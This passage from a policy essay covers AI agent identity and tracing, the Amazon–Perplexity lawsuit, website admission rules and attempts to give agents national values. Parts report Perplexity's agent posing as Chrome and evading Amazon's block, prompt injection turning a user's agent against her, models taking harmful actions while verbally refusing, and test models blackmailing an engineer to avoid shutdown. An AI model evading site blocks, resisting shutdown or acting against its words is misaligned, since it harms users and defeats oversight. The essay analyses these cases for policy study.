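| Visible identity | The traveller's name and what her agent searched for | Her name, passport details and booking | Her account and everything the agent did | Whatever it can obtain from the others |
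| Selective disclosure | What she chose to reveal, perhaps nothing | Her name, passport details and booking | The same, if it runs the agent for her | That it issued her a credential, plus whatever it can obtain from the others |
| Two-agency escrow | That the agent has a verified owner, and the agent's public name | Her name, passport details and booking | Nothing, if she runs the agent herself | One half of the link at each agency, and both halves after two legal orders |

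The airline learns the same facts in every row because it can't sell an international ticket without knowing who will travel. The design has more effect on what the fare sites learn, and on what a seller learns from a purchase that needs no name, such as an e-book.

Anonymity towards the provider is also harder than the last row suggests. China's system assumes that owners run their own agents, but Meta and OpenAI run Muse and Dots for their users, so they would still know whose agent each one was and what it did. In practice these companies are already a kind of escrow holder, since a court can order them to identify a user. Unlike a government agency, though, a provider may have a commercial use for the information.

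### Whether only attribution carries legal force

He and colleagues compare four ways to make agents accountable: monitoring them, giving them public reputations, preventing harmful actions, and attributing actions to a legally responsible person. They claim that only attribution carries legal force. For example, someone who watched every step of an anonymous agent's fraud would still not know whom to sue.

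A lawsuit usually needs a defendant, but knowing whom to sue doesn't guarantee a remedy. The traveller whose agent bought a non-refundable ticket knows which company provided the agent and may still lose 1,480 dollars. A defendant may also have no money.

Victims can also sometimes get a remedy without knowing who harmed them. A bank can reverse a payment to an unknown fraudster. Many countries have a fund, financed through motor insurance, that compensates people injured by unidentified drivers. Under product liability, the injured person needs to know who made the agent, but not who was using it. So the claim holds in a weaker form, which is that somebody who can pay must be identifiable, though not necessarily the user.

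Escrow can also make a remedy harder to get. The companion can't look up the owner of an agent that leaked his passport number, so he has to persuade an authority to start a trace. The authority might do that for a large fraud but probably not for a loss of 130 dollars. He et al. defend this restriction as necessary to keep names from businesses, because if victims could identify owners without an authority, companies that wanted to track owners could too.

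### When a trace leads to the wrong person, or to nobody

A fraudster can pay or pressure someone else to register agents for him. Even if tracing works as designed, it then leads to this straw owner, who may know little and have few assets. Checking each person only once keeps the fraudster's costs low, because one face scan is enough to register any number of agents. Some researchers expect a black market in verified owners, as has happened with other real-name systems. Requiring a new check for every tenth agent, for example, would raise the fraudster's costs and barely affect most users.

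If a thief copies the agent's secret key from the traveller's laptop, he can sign requests that lead back to her. The system has protections against substituting another agent during registration, but its designers assume that the owner's device is secure. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal the key, because the traveller's own agent would sign the harmful request. An investigator should therefore treat a trace as the start of an inquiry, not as proof of guilt. The trace may not even identify the right agent, since an agent and the helpers it creates can share one key.

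Courts often can't find out who owns a foreign agent. A Canadian court, for example, can't compel China's police ministry to identify an owner. He and colleagues argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests meet the receiving country's own legal standards. They predict that agents will end up in separate national or regional markets as a result. China's November rules let some foreigners register, for example with a permanent residence card, and foreign companies can apply with documents from a notary or law firm in their home country. Registering might help a Canadian company that trades in China, but it would take a lot of paperwork for someone who only wants an agent to book one flight.

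Someone who runs an agent such as OpenClaw at home can choose not to register it. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but they would struggle to spot one that signs in with its owner's password. The owner may still be easy to trace through the account, payment card or internet connection the agent uses. An identity system does little to help trace a careful criminal who avoids using their own account, card or connection.

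### Paying victims without naming the user

A deposit could compensate someone harmed by an agent while the agent's owner stays anonymous. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a system that ties each agent to a responsible human and sets aside collateral before the agent acts. They assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at almost no cost, so checking that an agent has an identity wouldn't be enough. They also argue that settling disputes afterwards is too slow when one bad action can empty an account immediately.

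An agent has to reserve part of its deposit for each transaction. If it had a single deposit of 2,000 dollars and cheated fifty people out of 1,480 dollars each, it would owe 74,000 dollars and the deposit would cover only the first victim in full. If it had to reserve 1,480 dollars for the first transaction, it would have only 520 dollars left to offer the next person. This works for purchases with a known price, but badly for a leaked passport number, where nobody knows the loss in advance. It also excludes people who can't afford to tie up the money.

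An insurer could cover larger losses. The agent would show proof of insurance, the victim would claim from the insurer, and only the insurer would know who the owner was. The insurer could raise her premium or refuse to renew the policy if her agent kept causing trouble. But the victim would need a right to claim directly from the insurer, which ordinary liability insurance doesn't give.

Making the provider liable seems simplest for Muse and Dots. The airline would need to know only that Meta or OpenAI was liable for the agent, and the provider could pay the victim and then decide whether its user was at fault. For an OpenClaw agent, a website could instead accept a deposit or insurance from the user. Criminals would still need to be identified, since a fraudster who can buy insurance under a false name may accept the premium as a cost of the fraud. But with these arrangements, courts could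 reserve traces for serious cases, and most users would never have to give their names to the sites their agents visit.

### What evidence would settle the choice

He and colleagues have promised to publish, where government rules allow, how much misuse they observe and how often authorities trace an agent. They have also promised not to treat a low number of traces as a success, because it could simply mean that few people use the system. To compare the designs, researchers would need more than these counts:

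- **Successful traces.** The useful figure is the share that reach the person actually responsible. If 100 traces all produce a name but 40 of the names belong to straw owners, the system has succeeded 60 times.
- **Wrongful disclosures.** For escrow, these are names released without a valid legal reason. For visible identity, they include names that companies leak or sell. An independent body would need access to both Chinese agencies' logs to count the first kind.
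- **Harm by unidentified agents.** Researchers could compare losses per million transactions for registered and unregistered agents. Honest people may be more willing to register, so introducing registration in some regions before others would give a fairer comparison.

A government could collect some of this evidence before making registration compulsory. It could have volunteers register 100 agents, stage a harmless violation with each, and count how often investigators trace the agent to the right person. It could also test the agencies by sending them tracing orders that lack signatures or a legal basis and counting how many they refuse.

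## Is the user's permission enough on another company's service?

An airline may know that an agent on its website is acting for the Toronto traveller, and what she has authorised it to do, and still refuse to serve it. She could object that she is allowed to search for fares and buy a ticket there herself, so it shouldn't matter if an agent does it for her. The airline could reply that she can let the agent use her account and her card, but not the airline's computers.

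Some people argue that a user may use any tool to do what she may do herself. Others argue that a service may decide which automated visitors to admit, whether for security, for fairness to other customers or for its own business. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court over this since November 2025.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has a built-in agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

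*Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), gives the company's version of how the dispute began. In late 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which made returns difficult. It agreed to stop until the two companies had settled on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as its conditions of use require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

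Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

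On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that she treated Comet's access as unauthorised because Amazon had refused it, regardless of the user's permission. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept entering Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. Her order would have barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to delete customer data they had collected there.

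The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, paused it in March (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) covers the decision) and overturned it on 4 August. Its reasoning went in three steps:

1. Only a browser contacts a website's server, and Comet runs on the user's computer. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated with Amazon's directly.
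2. Perplexity didn't gain access through the Assistant either. The law concerns access by a person, and the person here was the user, who had the help of a tool.
3. The law carries criminal penalties, so courts should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of the users who let Perplexity in.

The California claim failed for the same reasons. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the court refused on 10 September.

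On 21 September, in what appears to be the latest step in the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling depends on what those servers do.

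### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit avoided the question of whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal by finding that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's site at all. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Amazon could win under other laws. They were also predicting the likely outcome, since the case has not gone to trial.

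The ruling may not cover most consumer agents. OpenAI gives each of its Dots a separate computer, so a shop probably receives requests from OpenAI's equipment rather than the user's laptop. WSGR Data Advisor advises agent companies to avoid this kind of direct connection. The distinction is strange, because the user gives the same permission and the shop has the same worries in both cases.

In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service with customers, which could move the legal risk from Perplexity to those customers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman, whose comments follow the article, worries that people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check each site's rules before visiting. A shop would probably close a customer's account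 before suing her, though she could still lose her purchase history and any unused credit.

### How a website keeps agents out

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The customer agrees not to use agents, or to use only agents that identify themselves | The site must detect a breach and enforce the contract |
| A robots.txt file | The site publishes instructions about which automated visitors may read its pages | Software can ignore the instructions |
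| Blocking | The site looks for signs of automation, then shows a puzzle or refuses the request | Agents can solve puzzles and imitate people, and the site may block real customers |
| A list of admitted agents | The site lets in only agents it has approved | An agent can pretend to be an approved one |
| Signed requests | The agent's provider signs each request with a secret key, so the site can check who sent it | The site and the provider must both support the method |

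A list of admitted agents works much better with signed requests, which make impersonation difficult. The site still needs another way to decide which agents it ought to admit.

Chan expects sites to use a mixture of these methods. Sites already fight bots that copy their content, flood them with traffic or post spam, but an agent that can read images may defeat the puzzles meant to stop them. A site could respond by showing agents irrelevant content or by altering its pages in ways that people don't notice. These tactics work only while agents are easy to mislead, so progress against prompt injection would weaken them.

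Sites also have reasons to let some agents in. A shop that blocks an agent trying to buy something may lose the sale. A review site might admit an agent that proves a real person is behind the review, and a social network might admit one that labels its posts as AI-generated.

### The case for the website

The website's owner pays for the traffic and deals with whatever goes wrong. An agent that checks a fare every ten minutes for four weeks sends 4,032 requests to buy one ticket. Unidentified agents also make fraud harder to spot, because unusual speed and mechanical clicking are among the signs security staff look for.

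Ticket scalping was a problem before AI agents. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce seats. If courts had treated such software as only the user's tool, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue every broker separately.

Amazon adds that agents may serve its customers badly. Kaba writes that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. He also cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what agents might do (quoted in MLex, 2026).

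The security argument is strong, and Perplexity's alleged disguising of its agent makes it stronger. The argument about poor service is weaker. Agents have made bad purchases in experiments, but a customer can decide for herself that she would rather save time than find the best delivery option.

### The case for the user

Besides security, a shop has commercial reasons to block agents. Amazon earns money when people look at advertisements, but according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Comet's agent doesn't display sponsored products. An agent can also compare Amazon's prices with other shops' in seconds.

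Amazon has its own shopping agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Buy For Me, a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. By August 2025 Amazon had also used its robots.txt file to tell automated visitors from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to stay away. If every large shop did the same, a customer would need a different agent for each, and the shops would have little reason to let those agents tell her about cheaper offers elsewhere.

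Supporters of user choice also object to treating a breach of a website's rules as hacking. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes the US Supreme Court's 2021 warning that this could attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". EFF, a digital rights group, says large companies too often use the law to bully newcomers that make helpful tools for users.

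Amazon's treatment of Muse, Meta's agent, suggests that identification alone won't settle the dispute. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and customers who tried to shop with it saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the site's conditions of use. Constantin lists Amazon's complaints, which include that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. But Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether, and it argues that agents must respect a seller's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

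If a site uses identification mainly to turn rivals away, honest agents have a reason to hide their identity. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves is therefore more likely to work if sites also promise not to refuse them without a good reason.

### What banks and large platforms already have to allow

Budgeting apps raised the same problem years ago. Many logged in to bank accounts with their customers' passwords, and banks complained that they couldn't tell an app's login from a thief's. Under European Union rules that have applied since 2018, a bank must let a licensed company read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer consents, even if the bank has no contract with that company. In return, the company must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, and it must report any refusal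 to a regulator.

The United Kingdom has similar rules, while North America is further behind. A US regulator issued a rule on access to financial data in 2024, but in October 2025 a federal court barred it from enforcing the rule while the regulator reconsidered it. Canada passed a framework law in 2024, and its government planned to start with access to data and add payments by mid-2027. The Toronto traveller therefore can't yet rely on a right to have an app pay from her bank account.

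Data-portability law applies to more than banks. Under the GDPR, people can obtain data they have given to a company and, where technically feasible, have it sent directly to another. Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has also required the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users and the companies they authorise free and continuous access to the users' data.

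An Amazon customer in Lisbon could therefore let an agent collect her order history, but portability gives the agent no right to place an order. It also doesn't cover an airline's fares, because they aren't her personal data. These laws support the user's side by showing that access with consent can work without the service's agreement. They also show the limits of consent, since legislators had to create the right of access and, for banking, required licences and identification.

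### An airline that admits only its partner's agent

Suppose an airline sells the cheapest ticket that meets the traveller's terms, at 1,320 dollars, but blocks every outside agent except its partner travel company's. Her own agent can't see the fare, so it buys a ticket from another airline for 1,450 dollars. She loses as much as she would have through a hidden commission, even though her agent was loyal.

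Her agent could disguise itself as an ordinary browser. That might get her the cheaper ticket, but she would probably be breaking terms she had accepted, and the airline might cancel the booking. The agent should instead tell her that it couldn't check this airline. She could then spend a few minutes looking up the fare herself and save 130 dollars.

The law doesn't give her a clear right to insist. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind Canadian courts, and even in California it wouldn't require the airline to admit her agent. US airline litigation hasn't settled the matter either. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the federal hacking law in a dispute over access to Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in losses. Competition law usually lets companies choose their partners, and the exceptions mostly apply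 to companies with great market power.

The airline may have a good reason to prefer its partner, which might limit its searches and agree to cover losses from fraud. Offering the same terms to the traveller's agent would test this. The airline is managing a risk if it would accept the agent on those terms, but is probably protecting the partnership if it would still refuse.

### A neutral admission rule

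Open banking suggests what a fair rule for agents could contain:

- **Identification.** The agent shows which company provides it and that a user has authorised the task. The site doesn't get her name until it needs it.
- **Equal conditions.** The site applies the same security requirements to its own agent, its partners' agents and everyone else's.
- **Limits on conduct.** The site may cap searches, unpaid reservations and purchases of scarce goods, and may charge for unusually heavy traffic.
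- **Equal offers.** An admitted agent sees the same prices and stock as a person who visits the site.
- **Reasons and appeals.** The site may block a dangerous agent immediately, but must tell its provider why and let an outside body review the decision.

Somebody would have to check compliance, because favouritism can be hard to see. Chan points out that a site could secretly exempt some agents from its defences or answer their requests faster, though he had no evidence that this was happening. He wants consumer protection agencies to test agents. Those agencies could also look for favouritism by sending identical requests through several agents and comparing the prices, delays and refusals.

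Applying the rule to every website would go too far. A florist with one server shouldn't have to run an appeals process, and some agProviders are far more powerful than the shops their agents visit. If a florist got a large share of her orders through Muse and had to admit it, she would have little leverage to negotiate Meta's fees. An airline with several competitors on a route also loses sales if it refuses agents. The case for a binding rule is strongest where a large platform runs its own agent and customers have few good alternatives, which describes Amazon much better than most airlines. Smaller sites could keep the right to refuse agents if they disclose it openly, so that an agent can tell its user which shops it left out.

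## Can an agent be made to follow a country's values?

A website's rules apply only on that website, but governments want some rules to apply wherever an agent goes. When Canada launched its AI for All strategy in June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said AI could shorten waits in emergency rooms "if it is governed by Canadian values". Governments that use such phrases may want AI to obey local law and respect people's rights, to serve people well in their own languages and cultures, or to agree with an official political doctrine.

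An agent can meet one of these aims and miss the others. It could discuss the Toronto traveller's flight in perfect French and then pass her private messages to an advertiser.

### Local law and rights

In its AI for All strategy, the Government of Canada promises to make privacy a fundamental right in consumer law and to stop companies from misusing personal information for surveillance pricing, the practice of setting a customer's price based on what the seller knows about her. A booking agent, for example, would not be allowed to tell the airline about a wedding it had read about in the traveller's inbox.

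The promise won't bind anyone until it is put into legislation. The strategy is mostly about AI in general rather than agents. It mentions the spread of agents as one reason people need clearer signs of which systems are safe, and it offers every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents" without defining "trusted".

This is the easiest of the three aims to defend, because a legislature has voted on the rules, courts can interpret them, and they bind people as well as software. But a law can violate people's rights. A government that bans its critics from leaving the country could order every agent to refuse to book them tickets, and software would apply the ban more consistently than human travel agents would.

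### Languages and cultures

Canada also promises that AI systems within the federal government will work equally well in English and French. That promise doesn't cover consumer agents such as Muse or Dots, so a francophone who books through one gets whatever quality the provider offers. Canada will promote a national standard on accessible and equitable AI, published in 2025, and support Indigenous-led projects, including language models that communities build for themselves.

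Language affects what agents do as well as how they talk. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks, including travel planning and shopping, into 23 languages and ran five leading models on them. The table shows success rates for three of the models.

| Model | High-resource languages, such as English and French | Low-resource languages, such as Khmer and Tamil |
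|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 36.4% |

"High-resource" means developers have plenty of text in the language to train on. In a sample of failures, tool errors and pointless loops made up a larger share in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. Some Tamil failures occurred because the agent gave a tool its inputs in the wrong language. Part of the gap may come from the test, since the translations into low-resource languages also scored lower for quality. On one set of tasks, agents processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as much text in low-resource languages as in English, so users with a monthly limit would reach it sooner.

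None of the 23 languages is indigenous to Canada, so the results don't show how well an agent would serve a Cree speaker. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,600 everyday tasks from eight cultures, which local annotators refined. Agents remained brittle, especially on long tasks and when they had to complete a task without changing anything else.

Canada could check its promise by running the same tasks in both official languages, but it would need many tasks. With 200 independent tasks in each language and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so the test could easily miss a five-point gap.

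The main objection to cultural fit is that it can turn into stereotyping. If an agent hears a user speak Québec French and guesses what she eats, believes or can afford, it is serving an imagined average person instead of her.

### Official doctrine

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard turned these requirements into tests with two sets of questions. A service should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought not to answer and at most 5% of those it should answer, which include questions about China's political system and history. These rules cover what a model produces but not actions an agent takes, such as purchases or deletions.

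The United States has taken a narrower route. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies mainly to government rather than private companies (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought tells agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They must write the two principles into new contracts, give staff a way to report answers that break them, and be able to end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a problem.

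This is also about outputs. Vought's guidance says that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is true of most things an agent does.

Critics can object that neutrality is itself a political position. The White House order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases to keep out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Many Americans would call a model neutral only if it let them decide whether that is a bias. China's rules raise a more serious objection. They cover services for the public, so a citizen who disagrees with the state's doctrine can't lawfully be offered a service that leaves it out.

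Political doctrine has affected flight booking before. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told dozens of foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a separate country, and Air Canada changed its entry to "Taipei, CN". The flights themselves were unaffected. A government could go further with an AI agent and have it decline to book a trip.

### What a government can change

Some governments hope to influence AI by owning more of it. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) says AI's development should reflect "our interests and values". She rejects isolation, defines AI sovereignty as fewer dependencies and more leverage, and points to £500 million for British AI companies. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton argues that Australia must either build an AI industry or rent one from abroad forever, and promises Australians "domestic not just foreign AI". Both ministers discuss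 AI in general, and neither explains how a British or Australian agent would act differently from an American one.

| Means | Effect on an agent's answers | Effect on its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Can ban or require certain content | Can forbid a payment, a data transfer or a discriminatory choice, if somebody detects breaches |
| Procurement conditions | Make suppliers disclose and correct bias | Can demand logs, approvals and narrow permissions, but only for what the government buys |
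| Local evaluation | Finds poor or slanted answers in local languages | Finds failed tasks and harmful tool use, but doesn't fix them |
| Training data | Adds language, idiom and local knowledge | May improve tool use in that language; the effect on conduct depends on the training |
| System instructions | Change language, tone and stated views cheaply | Reduce some harmful actions, though the model can disregard them |
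| Domestic models and computing | Let a country choose the training | Keep the agent running, and put its operator within reach of local courts |

The case for sovereignty is strongest in the last row. Canada wants infrastructure that no foreign government can restrict or withdraw, and the American order that led Anthropic to cut off all users of two models showed that a foreign government can cause such a loss. But running a foreign model on a computer in Ontario would not make it more Canadian, because it would still give the same answers and buy the same tickets.

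### Whose values models express

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with national surveys. The models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to local ones for 71% to 81% of countries, but they still leaned toward Western values.

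In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined whether "local" is the right unit. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, a person's match with a model is 1 − |a − m| / R, where a is the person's answer, m is the model's and R is the number of options. If the person picks 5 on a five-point scale and the model picks 3, the match is 0.6. They then averaged the matches over all the questions.

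Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09. Within Europe, the models also agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and less religious. Depending on the model, a person's country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well they matched, about as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. Country and these characteristics together still left more than half the variation unexplained. So people in the same country differ widely in how well a given model represents them, and a model that moved towards the Bulgarian average would still match many Bulgarians poorly.

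The ten models came from American, French and Chinese companies, and the pattern of who matched was similar across them. That is bad news for anyone who expects a domestic developer to produce domestic values without trying. (Two models often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's opinion, so a high score can also be a sign of caution.)

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different prompts can bring a model's answers closer to those of local people. The researchers gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country, and measured the distance between each model's answers and local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

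Asking in the local language moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from national opinion. Telling GPT-5.4 which country the user came from closed about 2% of the gap, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer closed about 21%. The model therefore had some knowledge of national opinion but mostly didn't adopt it for the user. That may be for the best, since the user might not share that opinion.

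Prompts helped least for the United States, Britain and French-speaking Canada, where the models' usual answers needed only small, selective corrections and the models were bad at making them. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy were also hard, and these are the subjects on which a government might most want a model to represent its country accurately.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three local models: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting the answers of the population it was built for. The local models were much smaller, so a better-funded programme might do better, but a model clearly doesn't predict local answers better just because it is labelled national.

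### From answers to actions

All of those studies measured answers to survey questions, but an agent can give the approved answer and still do the opposite. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 models, five languages and 108 harmful workplace requests, such as leaking an employee's medical records. Each model had 21 ordinary tools that acted only on a simulated organisation.

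In one example, a user asked Llama 3.3 70B to set a recruitment filter to show only men. The model complied in English, Portuguese, Chinese and Hindi, but refused in Spanish. Across models, the results depended less on language. When system instructions told them to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and the rest tied. The worst case was a small, old model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of harmful actions was 1.2% in English and 40.2% in Hindi. An AI model translated the requests and no bilingual reviewer systematically checked them, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

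System instructions had a larger effect. Without the ethical guidance, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.8% to 13.6%. This is good evidence that a provider's instructions can change how an agent acts, at least for actions that most countries would condemn.

Bonás and colleagues also found that in about 8.6% of cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it carried out the harm while refusing or objecting in words. The true figure may be lower, because a human labeller who checked the AI judge's work agreed with only two-thirds of the cases it put in this category. A regulator who read only the text would have passed these agents. China's refusal tests and America's neutrality reports both assess text.

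Training shapes an agent more deeply than instructions do, but whether its effects carry over to new situations depends on how developers do it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but was not enough for agents.

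The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised a user about the user's own dilemma, worked as well as the best training on near-copies of the test. It also did better on a broader audit.
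- In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories of admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training a model on near-copies of a test could raise its score without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A government that trains a model on 2,000 approved answers should therefore expect approved answers to those questions but be unsure how the model will behave otherwise. Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to work better, as does including tools in the training, even when the task doesn't need them.

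But Anthropic was teaching a model not to blackmail people, a goal hardly anyone disputes. Nobody has shown that the method would work for Canadian views on bilingualism or Chinese views on national unity. *Claude's Constitution* warns that the model's behaviour may not always match even Anthropic's own principles.

### A national character or a floor of rights

Even if the training worked, a government would still have to decide which values to put in, and for how long. Vought's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Two related memos from April 2025 had already replaced the previous administration's (US Department of Energy, 2026). The official values for a department's agent could change twice during a five-year contract.

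One answer is to enforce a minimum set of rights and leave other choices to the user. In Canada, these rights might include privacy, protection from discrimination, and access for disabled people. The traveller would then decide what language her agent speaks, how much weight it gives to emissions, and whether it should prefer Canadian companies.

Suppose a foreign airline offers the flight for 1,320 dollars and a Canadian one offers it for 1,450. The user may gladly pay the extra 130 dollars to support a Canadian employer. But if the state built that preference into every agent, she would pay the extra without choosing to, just as she would with a hidden commission. Canada's strategy doesn't propose this, but the phrase "governed by Canadian values" is vague enough to include it.

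A single national character can also conflict with rights. In a country where most people disapprove of same-sex couples, an agent that matched public opinion might steer two women away from booking a double room, even if the law protects them. Canada would struggle to define a single character because its strategy supports French-speaking minorities and also Indigenous peoples' control over how they use AI.

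Defenders of a national character can fairly reply that user choice is weaker than it looks. Most people never change their settings, so leaving a decision to users often means leaving it to a company in California. A small culture could fade from everyday software without anyone having voted for that. The floor isn't neutral either, because people disagree about how far privacy should go.

This is a good argument for local defaults, and governments can fund language data and test foreign agents without writing an official personality. Users can change a default, but the legal floor has to be compulsory because it also protects other people, such as the tenants a landlord's agent is sorting. The floor's contents are political too, but citizens can challenge a statute in court and elect people to amend it, which is much harder to do with a preference trained into a model.

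I would therefore put only those values in the floor that a court could apply to an action.

### One ticket, three countries

Even a modest minimum standard becomes complicated when an agent acts across borders. The traveller might be in Toronto, while her agent's provider is American and the airline is based in Singapore.

Many differences between their laws are harmless, because the agent can follow the strictest one. If Canada bans surveillance pricing and Singapore allows it, the agent can withhold the data the airline would need for it. Singapore's law would not require the agent to reveal that she is going to a wedding.

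A real conflict arises when one law requires what another forbids. After the trip, the traveller asks the provider to delete her passport number, and Canadian privacy law says a company shouldn't keep personal information longer than it needs to. But a US court may have ordered the provider to preserve its records. In 2025 an American judge made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The airline may also have to keep its own copy under Singaporean rules, even if the provider deletes its copy. Training the agent in Canadian values would not let it satisfy everyone.

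Contracts complicate this further, because the provider's terms may send disputes to California and the airline's may choose Singaporean law. Courts don't always enforce such clauses. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a British Columbia woman bring her privacy claim in her home province, although Facebook's terms named California's courts. But a Canadian judgment is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Canada, which is another practical argument for domestic operators.

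*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent carry its identity, mandate, constraints, evidence and any rulings against it from one country to the next. The airline's computer could then read the Canadian conditions attached to the traveller's data. The paper compares agents to ships, which maritime law can hold liable even when the owner is far away or unknown. But a court can seize a ship and sell it, whereas a seized copy of an agent is worth nothing unless somebody has put up a deposit. Making rules machine-readable also doesn't settle which country's rule applies when two conflict.

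For now, a provider could publish which law it follows when two conflict. If the traveller enters her passport number on the airline's site herself, one fewer company and one fewer country will hold a copy.

Countries dealt with a similar problem in aviation by treaty. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which Canada, the United States and Singapore have all joined, the same basic rules on lost bags and delays apply to an international ticket wherever the airline is based. The countries agreed on who pays for a lost suitcase without first agreeing on their values, and they could do the same for a ticket that an agent should not have bought.
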